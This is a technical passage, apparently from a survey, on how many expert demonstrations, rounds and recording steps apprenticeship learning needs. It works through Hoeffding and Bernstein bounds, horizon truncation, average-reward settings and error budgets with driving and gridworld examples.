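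Abbeel and Ng are clearly right in one case, when some mixed policy has exactly the averaged totals μ̂_E. The projection method then brings the learner within ε/2 of μ̂_E in Euclidean length. No single entry of a vector exceeds its length, so the learner is also within ε/2 in every feature. Sampling error adds at most another ε/2 per feature, so the largest gap is at most ε. The algorithm is unchanged, and only the last lines of the proof differ. Abbeel and Ng give a full proof only for this case.

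The average of the demonstrations may not match any policy's expected feature totals, though. Suppose a slip road sends each car onto the left or right lane of a bridge with equal probability, and nobody can change lanes on the bridge. Every policy then has expected totals of (5, 5) for the two lanes. If six of ten demonstrations happen to start on the left, their average is (6, 4), which no policy can achieve in expectation. Abbeel and Ng mention the problem in a footnote and refer to a longer version of the paper, where they prove convergence to a small ball around the average. Zahavy and colleagues add that when the average lies outside the attainable set, the projection method's step can overshoot the newest policy and produce a mixture with a negative probability, so the step length has to stay between 0 and 1.

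The count with the factor k is enough even when the average μ̂_E is unattainable. The attainable totals form a convex set, and moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the Euclidean distance between them. The expert's true totals μ_E are already in the set, so they don't move. The attainable point nearest to μ̂_E is therefore no further from μ_E than μ̂_E is, and that distance is at most ε/2. The other ε/2 allows the loop to stop before it reaches that nearest point.

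The 1,280 demonstrations are also enough for a solver that minimises the largest single gap, provided the solver is exact, as a linear program is. The expert's own policy attains μ_E, which is within ε/2 of the estimate in every feature. The solver's best mixture is at least that close to the estimate, so its gaps from μ_E are at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. This bound leaves no room for error from an approximate solver. If the solver may miss the optimum by ε/3, the sampling error must also be at most ε/3, which takes 2,879 demonstrations.

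Syed and Schapire's theorem also divides the tolerance into thirds. Their features run from −1 to 1, which doubles the range and quadruples the count for a given tolerance. Because of the division into thirds, their formula gives nine times the count of the simple one, even if planning is perfect. *Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* has the same factor of nine between the lemma that bounds the sampling error and the theorem for the finished policy.

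| What the proof covers | 15 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean gap, Abbeel and Ng's theorem | 19,191 | 2,119,327 |
| Largest gap, exact solver | 1,280 | 2,120 |
| Largest gap, solver error up to ε/3 | 2,879 | 4,769 |
| Syed and Schapire's theorem as printed | 11,515 | 19,074 |

On the order of log k demonstrations can be too few in the open case, where the learner uses Euclidean projection and the demonstrated average is unattainable. Suppose a task has 1,000 features, each measured as a share between 0 and 1, and a driver can take either of two roads. The roads differ by 0.5 in the first feature and by 0.0153 in each of the other 999. A coin toss before each drive determines the weather, which raises or lowers all 1,000 shares by 0.2 on either road. The expert always takes a third road, whose shares are halfway between those of the other two. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.9, the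 learner has to match every share within 0.1.

Over 2,120 demonstrations, the good and bad weather don't quite balance, so every feature average is off by the same amount, typically about 0.0043. No choice of road can reproduce this shift. A solver that minimises the largest gap has an error of at most twice the shift, which is harmless. The Euclidean projection minimises the sum of squared gaps, so 999 small gaps in the same direction outweigh the one large feature. The projection moves the mixture towards one of the roads until the first feature is wrong by 16.3 times the shift, or about 0.07 in a typical run. The error exceeds 0.1 in roughly 16 per cent of runs, although the guarantee allows failure in only 5 per cent. If the true reward is the first feature, or its negative, that error becomes a loss greater than ε.

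The multiple grows with the number of features. Let the roads differ in the proportions (√k + 1, 1, …, 1), as they do here, and let η be the common shift. The projection moves along this direction by η times the sum of its entries divided by the sum of their squares:

(k + √k) / (2k + 2√k) = 1/2.

The first feature is therefore off by η(√k + 1)/2. More demonstrations shrink η, but if their number grows only as log k, η doesn't shrink fast enough to offset the growth of √k. Syed and Schapire's number, which is nine times as large, is enough for the example with 1,000 features. With 100,000 features, their formula gives 27,364 demonstrations, and the projection still fails about 60 per cent of the time.

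So the belief is correct when the average is attainable, but not in general. After the run, a designer can check whether the learner's totals are within ε/2 of the averaged demonstrations in every feature. If they are, the short proof applies and the smaller count is enough, even if the average is unattainable. In the failing runs of the road example, the first feature misses its average by more than 0.09 as a share, well over the permitted 0.05. The designer can fix this by keeping the same demonstrations and solving for the largest gap instead.

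### What low variance saves

Hoeffding's inequality has to cover the worst distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, a fair coin toss between the two ends, with variance 0.25. Most features of most experts vary much less. Bernstein's inequality uses the variance σ² of the shares:

P(|X̄ − p| > τ) ≤ 2 exp( −mτ² / (2σ² + 2τ/3) ).

With the union bound over k features, this requires

m ≥ (2σ² + 2τ/3) ln(2k/δ) / τ².

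In the driving task, τ is 0.05. If every feature has a variance of at most 0.01, meaning that its share varies by no more than about ten percentage points from drive to drive, the bracket is 0.02 + 0.033 and 137 demonstrations are enough. Hoeffding's inequality requires 1,280 for the same guarantee, about nine times as many.

The variance term is the smaller of the two. Even an expert with no variation would need 86 demonstrations by this formula, because the term 2τ/3 allows for rare, extreme drives. At stricter tolerances the variance term becomes the larger one and the saving grows. For ε = 0.1, Hoeffding's formula gives 127,939 demonstrations and Bernstein's gives 5,971. For a feature with the maximum variance of 0.25, at the original tolerance, Bernstein's formula gives 1,365, slightly more than Hoeffding's.

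How much a share varies depends largely on how long the feature persists. Suppose a feature is on half the time. If chance decides afresh every second, most of the variation averages out within a single drive, and the variance of the share is

(1 − γ)/(1 + γ) × 0.25 = 0.013.

If a feature's value in the first second holds for the whole drive, nothing averages out and the variance is 0.25. Lane features are close to this case when the driver picks a lane and stays in it. Rare features have low variance either way. A share between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its own square, so its variance can't exceed its mean. If a driver spends less than 1 per cent of the time in collision on average, the variance of that share is below 0.01.

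The designer seldom knows the variance beforehand, and it is a mistake to use an estimate from the demonstrations in the formula. Suppose the expert is stuck off the road for the whole drive in 5.5 per cent of drives. If none of 86 demonstrations is such a drive, the estimated variance is zero and 86 demonstrations are sufficient according to the formula, even though the true share differs from the estimate by more than the tolerance. This happens with probability 0.0077, but the union bound allows this feature a failure probability of only 0.05/15 = 0.0033.

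An empirical version of Bernstein's inequality allows for the uncertainty in the variance. With V the largest sample variance among the features, all k averages satisfy, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|X̄ − p| ≤ √( 2V ln(4k/δ) / m ) + 7 ln(4k/δ) / (3(m − 1)).

For V = 0.01, the right-hand side falls to 0.05 at m = 500. Not knowing the variance therefore raises the number of demonstrations needed nearly fourfold, from 137 to 500, which is still well below 1,280. The inequality holds for a value of m fixed in advance. Recomputing it after every drive and stopping at the first success gives it many chances to fail, so a designer who does this should divide δ among a planned number of checks.

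### Why the number of states does not appear

None of these formulas contains the number of states or any measure of the expert policy's complexity. The proof reduces each demonstration to k numbers, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to those numbers however the expert chooses actions, as long as the demonstrations are independent draws from the same behaviour. The expert's policy can therefore be random, or too complex for any program to store compactly.

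Abbeel and Ng's gridworld experiment shows the effect. The grid had 128 by 128 squares, or 16,384 states, divided into 64 blocks with one feature each. About one block in ten carried a reward, moves failed 30 per cent of the time, and the discount factor was 0.99. Abbeel and Ng compared their method with three that copy the expert's actions, averaging results over 20 random reward functions. The simplest repeated the expert's action in any square the expert had visited in the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned one rule for each block, either to match the expert's mix of actions there or to always take the expert's most frequent action.

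Feature expectation matching approached the expert's performance after a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two block-wise methods never reached the expert's performance, because an expert heading for a reward does not behave the same way throughout a block. Feature expectation matching needed even fewer trajectories when it was given the list of features with non-zero weights.

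The formulas require far more demonstrations than the experiment did. For 64 features, a normalised accuracy of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires 100,452 and the largest-gap count requires 1,570. Part of the difference arises because the experiment scored the best policy on the learner's list under one sparse reward, whereas the guarantee covers every reward within the budget at once.

Assumptions about the reward can greatly reduce the number of demonstrations needed. With a separate feature for every square of the grid, k would be 16,384, and the largest-gap formula would still give only 2,679 demonstrations, assuming that the absolute rewards of all the squares add up to at most 1. If the reward can be anywhere between −1 and 1 in every square, the budget B must be up to 16,384, and the count grows with B² because each total has to match within ε/B. A more careful argument uses the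 fact that the agent occupies one square at a time. The sum of the absolute errors in the shares is then at most √(16,384/m) on average, so a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of states is enough. Under either argument, the number required depends on the number of states once the designer stops assuming that a few known features determine the reward.

The planner already has the transition probabilities, so the demonstrations don't have to supply them, and a large state space makes planning slower without requiring more demonstrations. Syed builds this distinction into his definition of apprenticeship learning, where the number of trajectories may grow with k, 1/ε and the effective horizon but not with the number of states, while computing time may grow with all four.

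More demonstrations can't make up for information that the expert uses but the learner's states lack. The argument for unattainable averages assumed that some policy of the learner attains the expert's true totals, which holds if the learner's states contain everything the expert reacts to. But a driver who sees brake lights two cars ahead may avoid collisions that no policy can avoid when its state records only the closest car. The averages then converge to totals that no policy of the learner attains, and a gap remains however large m is.

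## How long each demonstration must be, and the cost of a long horizon

The counts so far are for demonstrations that run forever, but a real drive has to stop. Discounting gives late steps very little weight, so stopping early adds little error.

### Where to cut a demonstration

Suppose a recording keeps the first H states, s₀ to s_{H−1}. A missing state at step t would add at most γᵗ to a feature's total, so the missing part is at most

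γᴴ + γᴴ⁺¹ + … = γᴴ/(1 − γ).

Let ε_H be the error that the designer accepts in each total from cutting the recording short. The missing part stays within ε_H if γᴴ ≤ ε_H(1 − γ). Taking logarithms gives

H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))) / ln(1/γ).

Abbeel and Ng state this form in a footnote. Syed and Schapire replace ln(1/γ) by 1 − γ, which is never larger, and obtain a simpler rule that asks for slightly more steps:

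H ≥ ln(1/(ε_H(1 − γ))) / (1 − γ).

If the cut may remove 1 per cent of the largest possible total, ε_H(1 − γ) is 0.01 and the numerator is ln 100, about 4.6. The rule gives 47 steps at γ = 0.9 (the exact form gives 44) and 461 at γ = 0.99 (the exact form gives 459). In the driving task, a 47-second drive leaves out at most 0.1 out of a possible total of 10, and every further 23 seconds divides that error by ten.

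The rule limits the error in each total separately. The errors of k features can combine to a Euclidean length of √k × ε_H, so keeping that length within ε_H would take 60 steps instead of 47 for 15 unrelated features. For the driving features, 50 steps are enough because at most two of them equal 1 at once. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (2025) uses the exact form for a Euclidean error of ε/2 without a factor for k, which is correct when every state's feature vector has length at most 1.

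The truncation error counts twice in the final guarantee. If sampling error is at most a, the truncated average lies within a + ε_H of the expert's true totals. As before, an exact solver can double this distance, so the learner may end up 2a + 2ε_H from the expert. The same 2ε_H appears in Syed and Schapire's theorem. With ε = 1 and ε_H = 0.1, sampling error must be at most 0.4 instead of 0.5, which raises the number of demonstrations from 1,280 to 2,000. Longer drives require fewer extra demonstrations. Total recording time is lowest, at about 23 hours, with 1,518 drives of 55 seconds each.

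A designer can also compute the learner's totals over the same H steps as the expert's. The expert's policy then matches the truncated totals exactly, and the only remaining error is the difference between the parts of the two totals left out after step H, which is at most ε_H. With drives of 47 seconds, this method needs 1,580 demonstrations instead of 2,000.

### Stopping at random

Zahavy and colleagues mention an alternative, from a 2002 paper by Kakade and Langford, that ends the drive after each step with probability 1 − γ. The drive then reaches step t with probability γᵗ, so the undiscounted sum of a feature has the right mean and there is no truncation error. But a drive can be arbitrarily long. For a feature that always equals 1, the sum is the length of the drive, which has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5 at γ = 0.9. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly because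 the sum is unbounded.

Keeping only the last state of each drive removes this problem. The drive stops at step t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, so the mean of a feature in the final state is exactly 1 − γ times its expected discounted total. That value lies between 0 and 1, and the original proof applies unchanged. The driving task needs 1,280 drives averaging ten seconds each, or about 3.6 hours of driving. The driver should not know in advance when a drive will end, since people may drive differently near the end.

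This scheme loses the benefit of low variance. A single state either has the feature or doesn't, so a feature that is on half the time has the maximum variance of 0.25, however quickly it changes during the drive.

### Fixed total or fixed fraction

The number of demonstrations depends on ε(1 − γ), so the cost of a longer horizon depends on what the designer holds fixed.

If the tolerated loss ε stays at 1 in total reward while γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the number of demonstrations required grows 100-fold, because it scales as 1/(1 − γ)². The largest possible total reward also rises from 10 to 100, so the tolerated loss falls from 10 per cent of that total to 1 per cent. If ε instead rises to 10, the normalised accuracy stays at 0.1 and the number of demonstrations stays at 1,280, but each demonstration must be longer. The table sets the truncation error at a tenth of ε and assumes one step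 per second.

| | γ = 0.9, ε = 1 | γ = 0.99, ε = 1 | γ = 0.99, ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised accuracy | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Endless demonstrations | 1,280 | 127,939 | 1,280 |
| Steps after truncation | 47 | 691 | 461 |
| Truncated demonstrations | 2,000 | 199,905 | 2,000 |
| Hours of recording | 26 | 38,371 | 256 |

A designer who cares about the share of time spent in the right lane should fix the allowed loss as a fraction of the horizon. If every second in collision matters equally, the designer should fix the total loss instead. With a fixed total, a longer horizon makes the problem harder because the learner has more time in which to lose the same amount.

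Shortening the time step does not change the number of demonstrations needed for the same task, provided γ and ε are both rescaled. Abbeel and Ng's simulator runs at ten steps a second, so an effective horizon of ten seconds is 100 steps and γ is 0.99. The feature totals now count tenths of a second, so a tolerance of one second becomes ε = 10. The formula still gives 1,280 drives, each lasting 461 steps, or 46 seconds. A designer who changes γ but leaves ε at 1 will calculate that the same task needs a hundred times as many drives.

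The hundredfold increase also assumes the worst-case variance. For a feature that turns on or off at random, independently at each step, Bernstein's inequality gives a bound of 153 demonstrations at γ = 0.9 and 1,496 at γ = 0.99 with ε fixed at 1, a roughly tenfold increase. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) proves a related result for a learner that also explores the environment. Its bounds are horizon-free and scale with the variance of the returns, so they tighten as the system becomes more deterministic.

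### Learning with a shorter horizon than the true one

Since long horizons can be expensive, a designer might learn with a smaller discount factor than the true one. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that this often gives better results when expert data are scarce. Let γ₀ be the true discount factor, γ̂ the one used for learning, and N the number of recorded state-action pairs. For rewards between 0 and 1, they bound the loss by

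2/(1 − γ̂)² × √( ln(|S||Π|/(2δ)) / (2N) ) + (γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂)),

where |S| is the number of states and |Π| counts the policies that are optimal for some reward at γ̂.

The first term is the error from limited data. It grows with γ̂, partly because more policies are optimal for some reward when the horizon is longer, and a larger set of candidate policies is easier to overfit. The second term is the error from short-sighted planning, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. The sum is smallest at an intermediate γ̂. Xu and colleagues used cross-validation to choose the discount factor together with the reward, and their results on four tasks agreed with the analysis.

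The argument does not apply well to feature expectation matching. Its data term comes from fitting the expert's actions with a growing set of policies. Matching instead reduces the demonstrations to k numbers, whose worst-case error, as a fraction of the largest total, does not depend on γ.

The loss from short-sightedness can still be severe. For γ₀ = 0.99 and γ̂ = 0.9, the second term is 90 out of a possible 100. Matching has a similar worst case. Suppose the learner has some feature for the first six or seven seconds while the expert avoids it, and then the two swap permanently. At γ = 0.9 the early and late differences cancel, but at γ = 0.99 the expert's discounted total is higher by about 87. Shortening the horizon is therefore safe only if the designer has some reason to think early behaviour resembles later behaviour.

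### Tasks that end

Some tasks have a natural end, such as parking a car. If an episode lasts H steps and there is no discounting, the total of a feature between 0 and 1 lies between 0 and H. Dividing by H turns it into a share, and the proof continues with H in place of 1/(1 − γ), a substitution that Zahavy and colleagues also point out:

m ≥ 2H² ln(2k/δ)/ε².

With k = 15 and ε = 1, ten-step episodes require 1,280 demonstrations and hundred-step episodes require 127,939. A recording that covers the whole episode has no truncation error. When an episode ends early, the designer can set all features to zero for the remaining steps.

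The factor H² comes from the range of the totals, so it disappears when the total itself can't exceed 1. Take a feature that equals 1 at the moment the car reaches its parking space and 0 at every other step. Its total is 1 if the driver succeeds and 0 otherwise, whether the attempt may last 20 steps or 2,000. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the total directly, and if every feature is of this kind the requirement is

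m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε².

With ε = 0.1, this gives 1,280 demonstrations for any H. If parking earns a reward of 1, this tolerance lets the learner's success rate fall ten percentage points below the expert's. The same holds with discounting, since a feature that occurs once adds at most 1 to its discounted total.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) similarly separates episode length from reward scale by assuming that an episode's total reward lies between 0 and R. With rewards between 0 and 1 at each step, R can be as large as H. Feature expectation matching needs this bound to hold for each feature's total, because bounding only the true reward does not limit how much the other totals can vary.

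Many tasks combine both kinds of feature. Suppose a trip lasts 100 seconds, each second in the wrong lane lowers the total reward by at most 1, and a crash can happen only once and lowers it by at most 50. The designer tolerates a loss of 10 and limits the weights by shares, as in the tolerances for separate features above. The lane feature can change the total by 100, so it needs 1,280 demonstrations. The crash feature can change it by only 50, so it needs 320. The designer therefore needs 1,280 demonstrations because of the lane feature, even though a crash is far worse than a second in the wrong lane.

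### One long recording

In practice, the data are often one long recording, which counts as only one demonstration. Discounting also gives nearly all of that recording very little weight. At γ = 0.9, the steps after the first 47 seconds together carry less than 1 per cent of the weight.

Cutting it into pieces of 47 seconds doesn't produce independent demonstrations either. Each piece starts where the last one ended, so a driver who ends one piece in the right lane starts the next one there. The pieces also start mid-drive, while the learner may have to start from a slip road. Restarting the task for each recording solves both problems.

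If restarts are impossible, the designer can change the objective to the average reward per step over an endless run. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with the Average Reward Criterion* (Wu, Ke and Wu, 2023) adopts this objective partly because it doesn't require knowing the expert's discount factor. The feature totals become long-run averages, which lie between 0 and 1. These averages do not depend on the starting state if the process is ergodic, meaning here that every state can eventually lead to every other and the process does not move in a fixed cycle. A crash that ends the drive for good would violate this condition.

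For an ergodic process, the averages over a single recording converge to the expert's true averages. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) use this fact in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, which models large populations whose members react to the population's overall behaviour. But the ergodic theorem they cite gives no convergence rate, and they then assume that the learner knows the averages.

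The rate depends on how slowly the behaviour changes. Suppose that each second the driver picks a lane afresh with probability 0.05, always with the same preferences, and otherwise stays in the same lane. The correlation between two moments then falls by 5 per cent for each second between them. Over a long recording, the variance of the average is about 1.95/0.05 = 39 times what it would be for the same number of independent observations. An hour of driving contains 3,600 steps but gives an average only about as precise as one from 92 independent observations. Matching the variance of 1,280 independent observations takes about 14 hours.

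A proof for a finite recording usually relies on the mixing time, which is the number of steps after which the distribution over states is within 1/8 of its long-run form, whatever the starting state. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability of any event. In the lane example the mixing time is at most 41 seconds. After j mixing times the distance is at most 4⁻ʲ, so a designer can keep one state every nine mixing times and treat the kept states as independent. For 1,280 states, treating them as independent adds less than 0.005 to the failure probability, but collecting them takes 131 hours of driving. The designer also needs a reliable upper bound on the mixing time, which may not be available.

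### Average reward without a known mixing time

*Unknown mixing times in apprenticeship and reinforcement learning* avoids that requirement by drawing states exactly from the expert's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time that the expert spends in each state. The paper shows that

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ)/ε²

independent draws bring every estimated average within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ. For 15 features, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,280 draws. The proof allows for values between −1 and 1, so with features between 0 and 1 the same 1,280 draws in fact bring the averages within 0.05. With an exact solver, this limits the learner's loss to 0.1 per step.

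The draws come from coupling from the past, which Propp and Wilson published in 1996. This technique requires an expert who can say what they would do in any state, so a passive recording is not enough.

1. For every state, ask the expert for an action and draw the next state from the known transition probabilities. The result is a random map from states to states, which represents the last step before the present.
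2. If the map sends every state to the same place, return that state.
3. Otherwise draw a new map for the step before, apply it ahead of the maps already drawn, and check again.

A process that has been running forever is already in its stationary distribution. Once the combined map sends every state to the same state, the present state no longer depends on where the process was before those steps, so the returned state is the one this process would occupy now.

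The paper's example has two states. From the right state the process always moves left, and from the left state it stays or moves right with equal probability, so in the long run it spends 2/3 of its time on the left. With probability 1/2, the latest map sends both states left, in which case the procedure returns "left". Otherwise the latest map swaps the two states, and the procedure looks at the map before it. If that map sends both states left, the swap changes the answer to "right", and this sequence of two maps has probability 1/4. Continuing back through earlier maps gives "left" a total probability of 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3, which matches the long-run fraction.

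Simulating forward from both states until the chains meet would give the wrong answer, because they can only meet on the left. Guessing a mixing time also introduces bias. A chain that starts on the right is on the left with probability 0.5 after two steps and 0.625 after four. In the paper's simulation, a guess of 30 steps removed the visible bias, but coupling from the past needs only two steps per draw on average here.

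The number of expert queries per draw is on the order of the number of states times the mixing time. With 100 states and a mixing time of 41, that is about 4,100 queries per draw, or about 5 million for 1,280 draws, ignoring constant factors. The algorithm doesn't need to know the mixing time in advance.

The paper therefore offers a second method that asks the expert for two trajectories in each round of the matching loop. The method draws a starting state from the learner's stationary distribution, which can be computed because the learner knows the environment. From that state, the first trajectory follows the expert throughout, while the second takes the learner's action first and then follows the expert. The method sums the features along each trajectory until the two reach the same state. The second sum minus the first equals, in expectation, the learner's long-run feature averages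 minus the expert's.

Two trajectories meet after at most 2|S| × T_mix steps on average (8,200 in the example), where |S| is the number of states and T_mix is the expert's mixing time. The difference between the sums can be much smaller if few states have non-zero features, which reduces the number of rounds. But the expert must remain available throughout learning and be willing to continue from states the learner chose, including the middle of a collision.

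A designer who has only one recording and no access to the expert still needs outside knowledge of how quickly the behaviour mixes, even if they estimate the expert's policy from the recording and then compute its stationary distribution. According to the paper, an error of ε in the policy at each state can grow to an error on the order of T_mix × ε in the stationary distribution.

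## Adding the errors of the planner and of an unknown environment

The demonstration counts above assume that the matching loop reaches its target and, for the most part, that the planner makes no mistakes. A designer can reduce both kinds of error by using more computing time. Error from an unknown environment is harder to reduce, because someone has to collect data about the environment.

### Why the loop stops

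Let d be the Euclidean distance from the loop's current average μ̄ to the demonstrated average μ̂_E. The planner returns the policy whose feature expectations μ′ lie furthest in the direction from μ̄ to μ̂_E. If some policy attains μ̂_E, then μ′ lies at least as far in that direction as μ̂_E does. The triangle with corners μ̄, μ̂_E and μ′ therefore has an angle of at least 90 degrees at μ̂_E.

The loop then moves to the point between μ̄ and μ′ that is closest to μ̂_E. If the angle is exactly 90 degrees, the new distance is dp/√(d² + p²), where p is the distance from μ̂_E to μ′. A wider angle makes it shorter. Let D be the largest distance between any two attainable points. Since p is at most D,

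d_new ≤ d × D/√(D² + d²).

While d is above the tolerance τ, each round multiplies the distance by at most the fixed factor D/√(D² + τ²). The loop starts at a distance of at most D, so the number of rounds is at most

ln(D/τ) / ln √(1 + τ²/D²) ≈ (2D²/τ²) ln(D/τ).

Every feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). The attainable points therefore fit into a k-dimensional box with sides of that length, and D is at most the diagonal, √k/(1 − γ). With τ = ε, this gives the bound in Theorem 1 of Abbeel and Ng:

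O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) ).

The printed lemma uses k/(1 − γ) for D, which would put k² in the bound, but the proof of the theorem uses √k/(1 − γ). The value in the proof is correct because it is the length of the box's diagonal.

In the driving task, the loop has to come within ε/2 = 0.5 of the demonstrated average, and D is at most 38.7. The bound is 52,202 rounds, or about 783,000 with the lemma's larger factor.

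The logarithm is unnecessary. Squaring and inverting the inequality for a single round gives

1/d_new² ≥ 1/d² + 1/D².

Each new policy increases 1/d² by at least 1/D², so n policies bring the loop within D/√n of the target. Getting within τ of the target therefore takes at most D²/τ² policies, which is 6,000 in the driving task. This bound drops to 1,600 because the driving features' five position totals always add up to 10 and their ten distance totals add up to at most 10, so no two attainable points are more than 20 apart.

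In practice the loop converges much faster than the argument above guarantees. In Abbeel and Ng's gridworld, only one feature equals 1 at a time, so D is √2 when the totals are expressed as shares of time. The argument then guarantees a distance of at most 0.25 after 31 policies. The average distance over their 40 runs stayed below 0.04 throughout the 30 rounds they plotted.

If no policy attains μ̂_E, the angle can be less than 90 degrees. The standard analysis of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm then shows that the loop approaches the nearest attainable point, with a bound about four times as large.

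If the planner's policy falls short of the best one by up to ε_P under weights of length 1, the loop may stop making progress at a distance of ε_P from the expert's feature expectations. The projection method uses weights whose length is the current distance d, so the rewards shrink as the loop gets closer, and the same planning error matters more. For example, an error of 0.05 at d = 0.5 is equivalent to an error of 0.1 under weights of length 1. Rescaling the weights to length 1 before each call to the planner avoids this problem.

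### Fewer rounds with multiplicative weights

The game-playing algorithm of Syed and Schapire needs far fewer rounds when there are many features. Their theorem asks for

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²),

where ε′ is the part of the tolerated loss reserved for stopping after T rounds. The count grows with ln k because the weights start equal and change by multiplication. If the learner keeps falling behind on one feature, that feature's share of the weight grows exponentially, so it dominates after a number of rounds proportional to ln k.

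Syed compares this with O(k log k) rounds for the projection method and O(k) rounds for his variant of it, which uses Blackwell's approachability theorem, a result about repeated games with vector payoffs. The projection method itself needs only O(k) rounds when the average is attainable, by the argument above.

The constant 9/2 appears too small. The algorithm multiplies each gap between learner and expert by 1 − γ, adds 2 and divides by 4 to bring the result between 0 and 1. Undoing this rescaling should multiply the algorithm's error by 4/(1 − γ), but Syed's line-by-line proof multiplies it by 1/(1 − γ). Restoring the missing 4 raises the number of rounds the proof requires to 72 ln k/(ε′(1 − γ))², sixteen times as many. The correction does not change the order of growth or the number of demonstrations.

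With features between 0 and 1, a designer can fix the problem by leaving out the division by 4. In each round, the weight of feature i is multiplied by exp(−ηgᵢ), where gᵢ is the learner's total minus the expert's, times 1 − γ, and η = √(2 ln k/T). The standard bound for this update gives

T ≥ 2 ln k / (ε′(1 − γ))²,

which is less than half the printed number.

### One budget for all the errors

Syed and Schapire's Theorem 2 combines every source of error in a single inequality. Let a be the sampling error in each of the expert's feature totals and c the error from stopping the loop early. The loss is at most

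2a + c + 2ε_F + ε_P + 2ε_H + 2ε_R/(1 − γ),

less the game value v*, which is never negative.

| Error | Cause | Times counted |
|---|---|---|
| a | Too few demonstrations | 2 |
| c | Too few rounds of the loop | 1 |
| ε_F | Inexact feature totals for a planned policy | 2 |
| ε_P | A planned policy that is not quite the best | 1 |
| ε_H | Demonstrations cut short | 2 |
| ε_R/(1 − γ) | A reward that is not exactly linear in the features | 2 |

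Sampling and truncation errors count twice, as before. ε_F also counts twice, because the proof replaces the planned policies' true totals with computed ones and later changes back. The planning and early stopping errors each count once. The last term counts twice because replacing the fitted linear reward with the true one can add an error of up to ε_R/(1 − γ) for the learner and the same for the expert.

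Syed and Schapire set a and c to the same value ε′, so ε′ counts three times:

ε′ = (ε − 2ε_F − ε_P − 2ε_H − 2ε_R/(1 − γ)) / 3.

The number of demonstrations is then

m ≥ 2 ln(2k/δ) / (ε′(1 − γ))².

In the running example, suppose the signs are known, the reward is perfectly linear, and ε_F, ε_P and ε_H all equal 0.05. These errors use up 0.25 of the tolerated loss of 1, leaving ε′ = 0.75/3 = 0.25. By the theorem, 20,471 demonstrations and 19,498 rounds are then enough. Under the simple truncation rule, each drive lasts 53 seconds, so the demonstrations take about 301 hours to record.

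Estimation error alone required 1,280 demonstrations, one-sixteenth as many. A factor of four comes from halving the sampling error allowed in each total, from 0.5 to 0.25. The other factor of four comes from the theorem's wider feature range. (A designer can keep a bad feature between 0 and 1 by using 1 minus its value.)

The allowed error also doesn't have to be split equally between a and c. It makes sense to allot most of it to sampling error, because demonstrations take an expert's time and rounds take only computer time. The table keeps ε_H at 0.05, and its middle rows use the sharper counts for features between 0 and 1. The last row replaces the loop with the linear program that Syed describes for environments with an explicit model. Solving that program exactly removes c, ε_F and ε_P.

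| Method | a | c | Demonstrations | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem as printed | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20,471 | 19,498 |
| Features between 0 and 1, adjusted update | 0.25 | 0.25 | 5,118 | 8,666 |
| Same, with more rounds | 0.35 | 0.05 | 2,611 | 216,645 |
| Exact linear program | 0.45 | 0 | 1,580 | none |

The amount of computation needed to reduce ε_P and ε_F depends on the method used. Value iteration, a standard planning method, repeatedly updates an estimate of the best achievable value from each state, and each sweep multiplies the error by γ. In the driving task, 85 sweeps keep the loss from planning below 0.05, and another 22 reduce it tenfold. Solving a system of linear equations for each feature gives a policy's totals exactly.

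Estimating those totals by simulation takes much more computation. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with probability 0.95, that all 15 estimates stay within 0.05 of the true totals in every one of 19,498 rounds if the designer simulates about 325,000 drives per round, or more than six billion in all. These drives don't require the expert, and in a large environment the designer may be unable to compute the totals exactly.

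### Learning the environment from the expert alone

If the transition probabilities are unknown, a model of them can be fitted to the expert's demonstrations. But the demonstrations contain little information about the effects of actions that the expert never takes, so a planner using the model might choose such an action because of an error in the model.

Syed and Schapire sketch a pessimistic solution. They estimate transition probabilities from the demonstrations and keep the estimates only for the state-action pairs that the expert visits often. Their model sends every other transition to a "dead state", so the planner has no reason to rely on situations the expert seldom met. Using this model adds only O(ε) to the loss if the number of demonstrations is at least

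O( |S|³|A|/(8ε³) × ln(|S|³|A|/(δε)) + |S||A| ln(2|S||A|/δ) ),

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. For 100 states, 5 actions, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 11.5 million, and doubling the number of states multiplies it by more than eight. The count that needed only the k feature totals did not depend on the number of states at all.

The |S|³ factor comes from a proof technique that Abbeel and Ng (2005) used in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* for a related problem, where the reward is known and the environment is not. With their inequality, estimating the distribution over |S| possible next states to within ε takes about |S|²/(4ε²) visits to a state-action pair. There are |S||A| such pairs, and the proof has to cover any pair that appears in at least a fraction η/(|S||A|) of the trials. Collecting enough visits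 to the rarest of these pairs takes on the order of |S|³|A|/(ηε²) trials. The cube comes partly from the choice of inequality, since sharper bounds need visits proportional to |S| instead of |S|², which would reduce the cube to a square.

Errors in the transition probabilities become losses of reward through what Abbeel and Ng call the Simulation Lemma. Suppose a model's next-state distributions are accurate to within ε, except for state-action pairs that a policy reaches with probability at most η in a trial of H steps. If rewards are at most R_max, the policy's value in the model differs from its true value by at most

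H²εR_max + ηHR_max.

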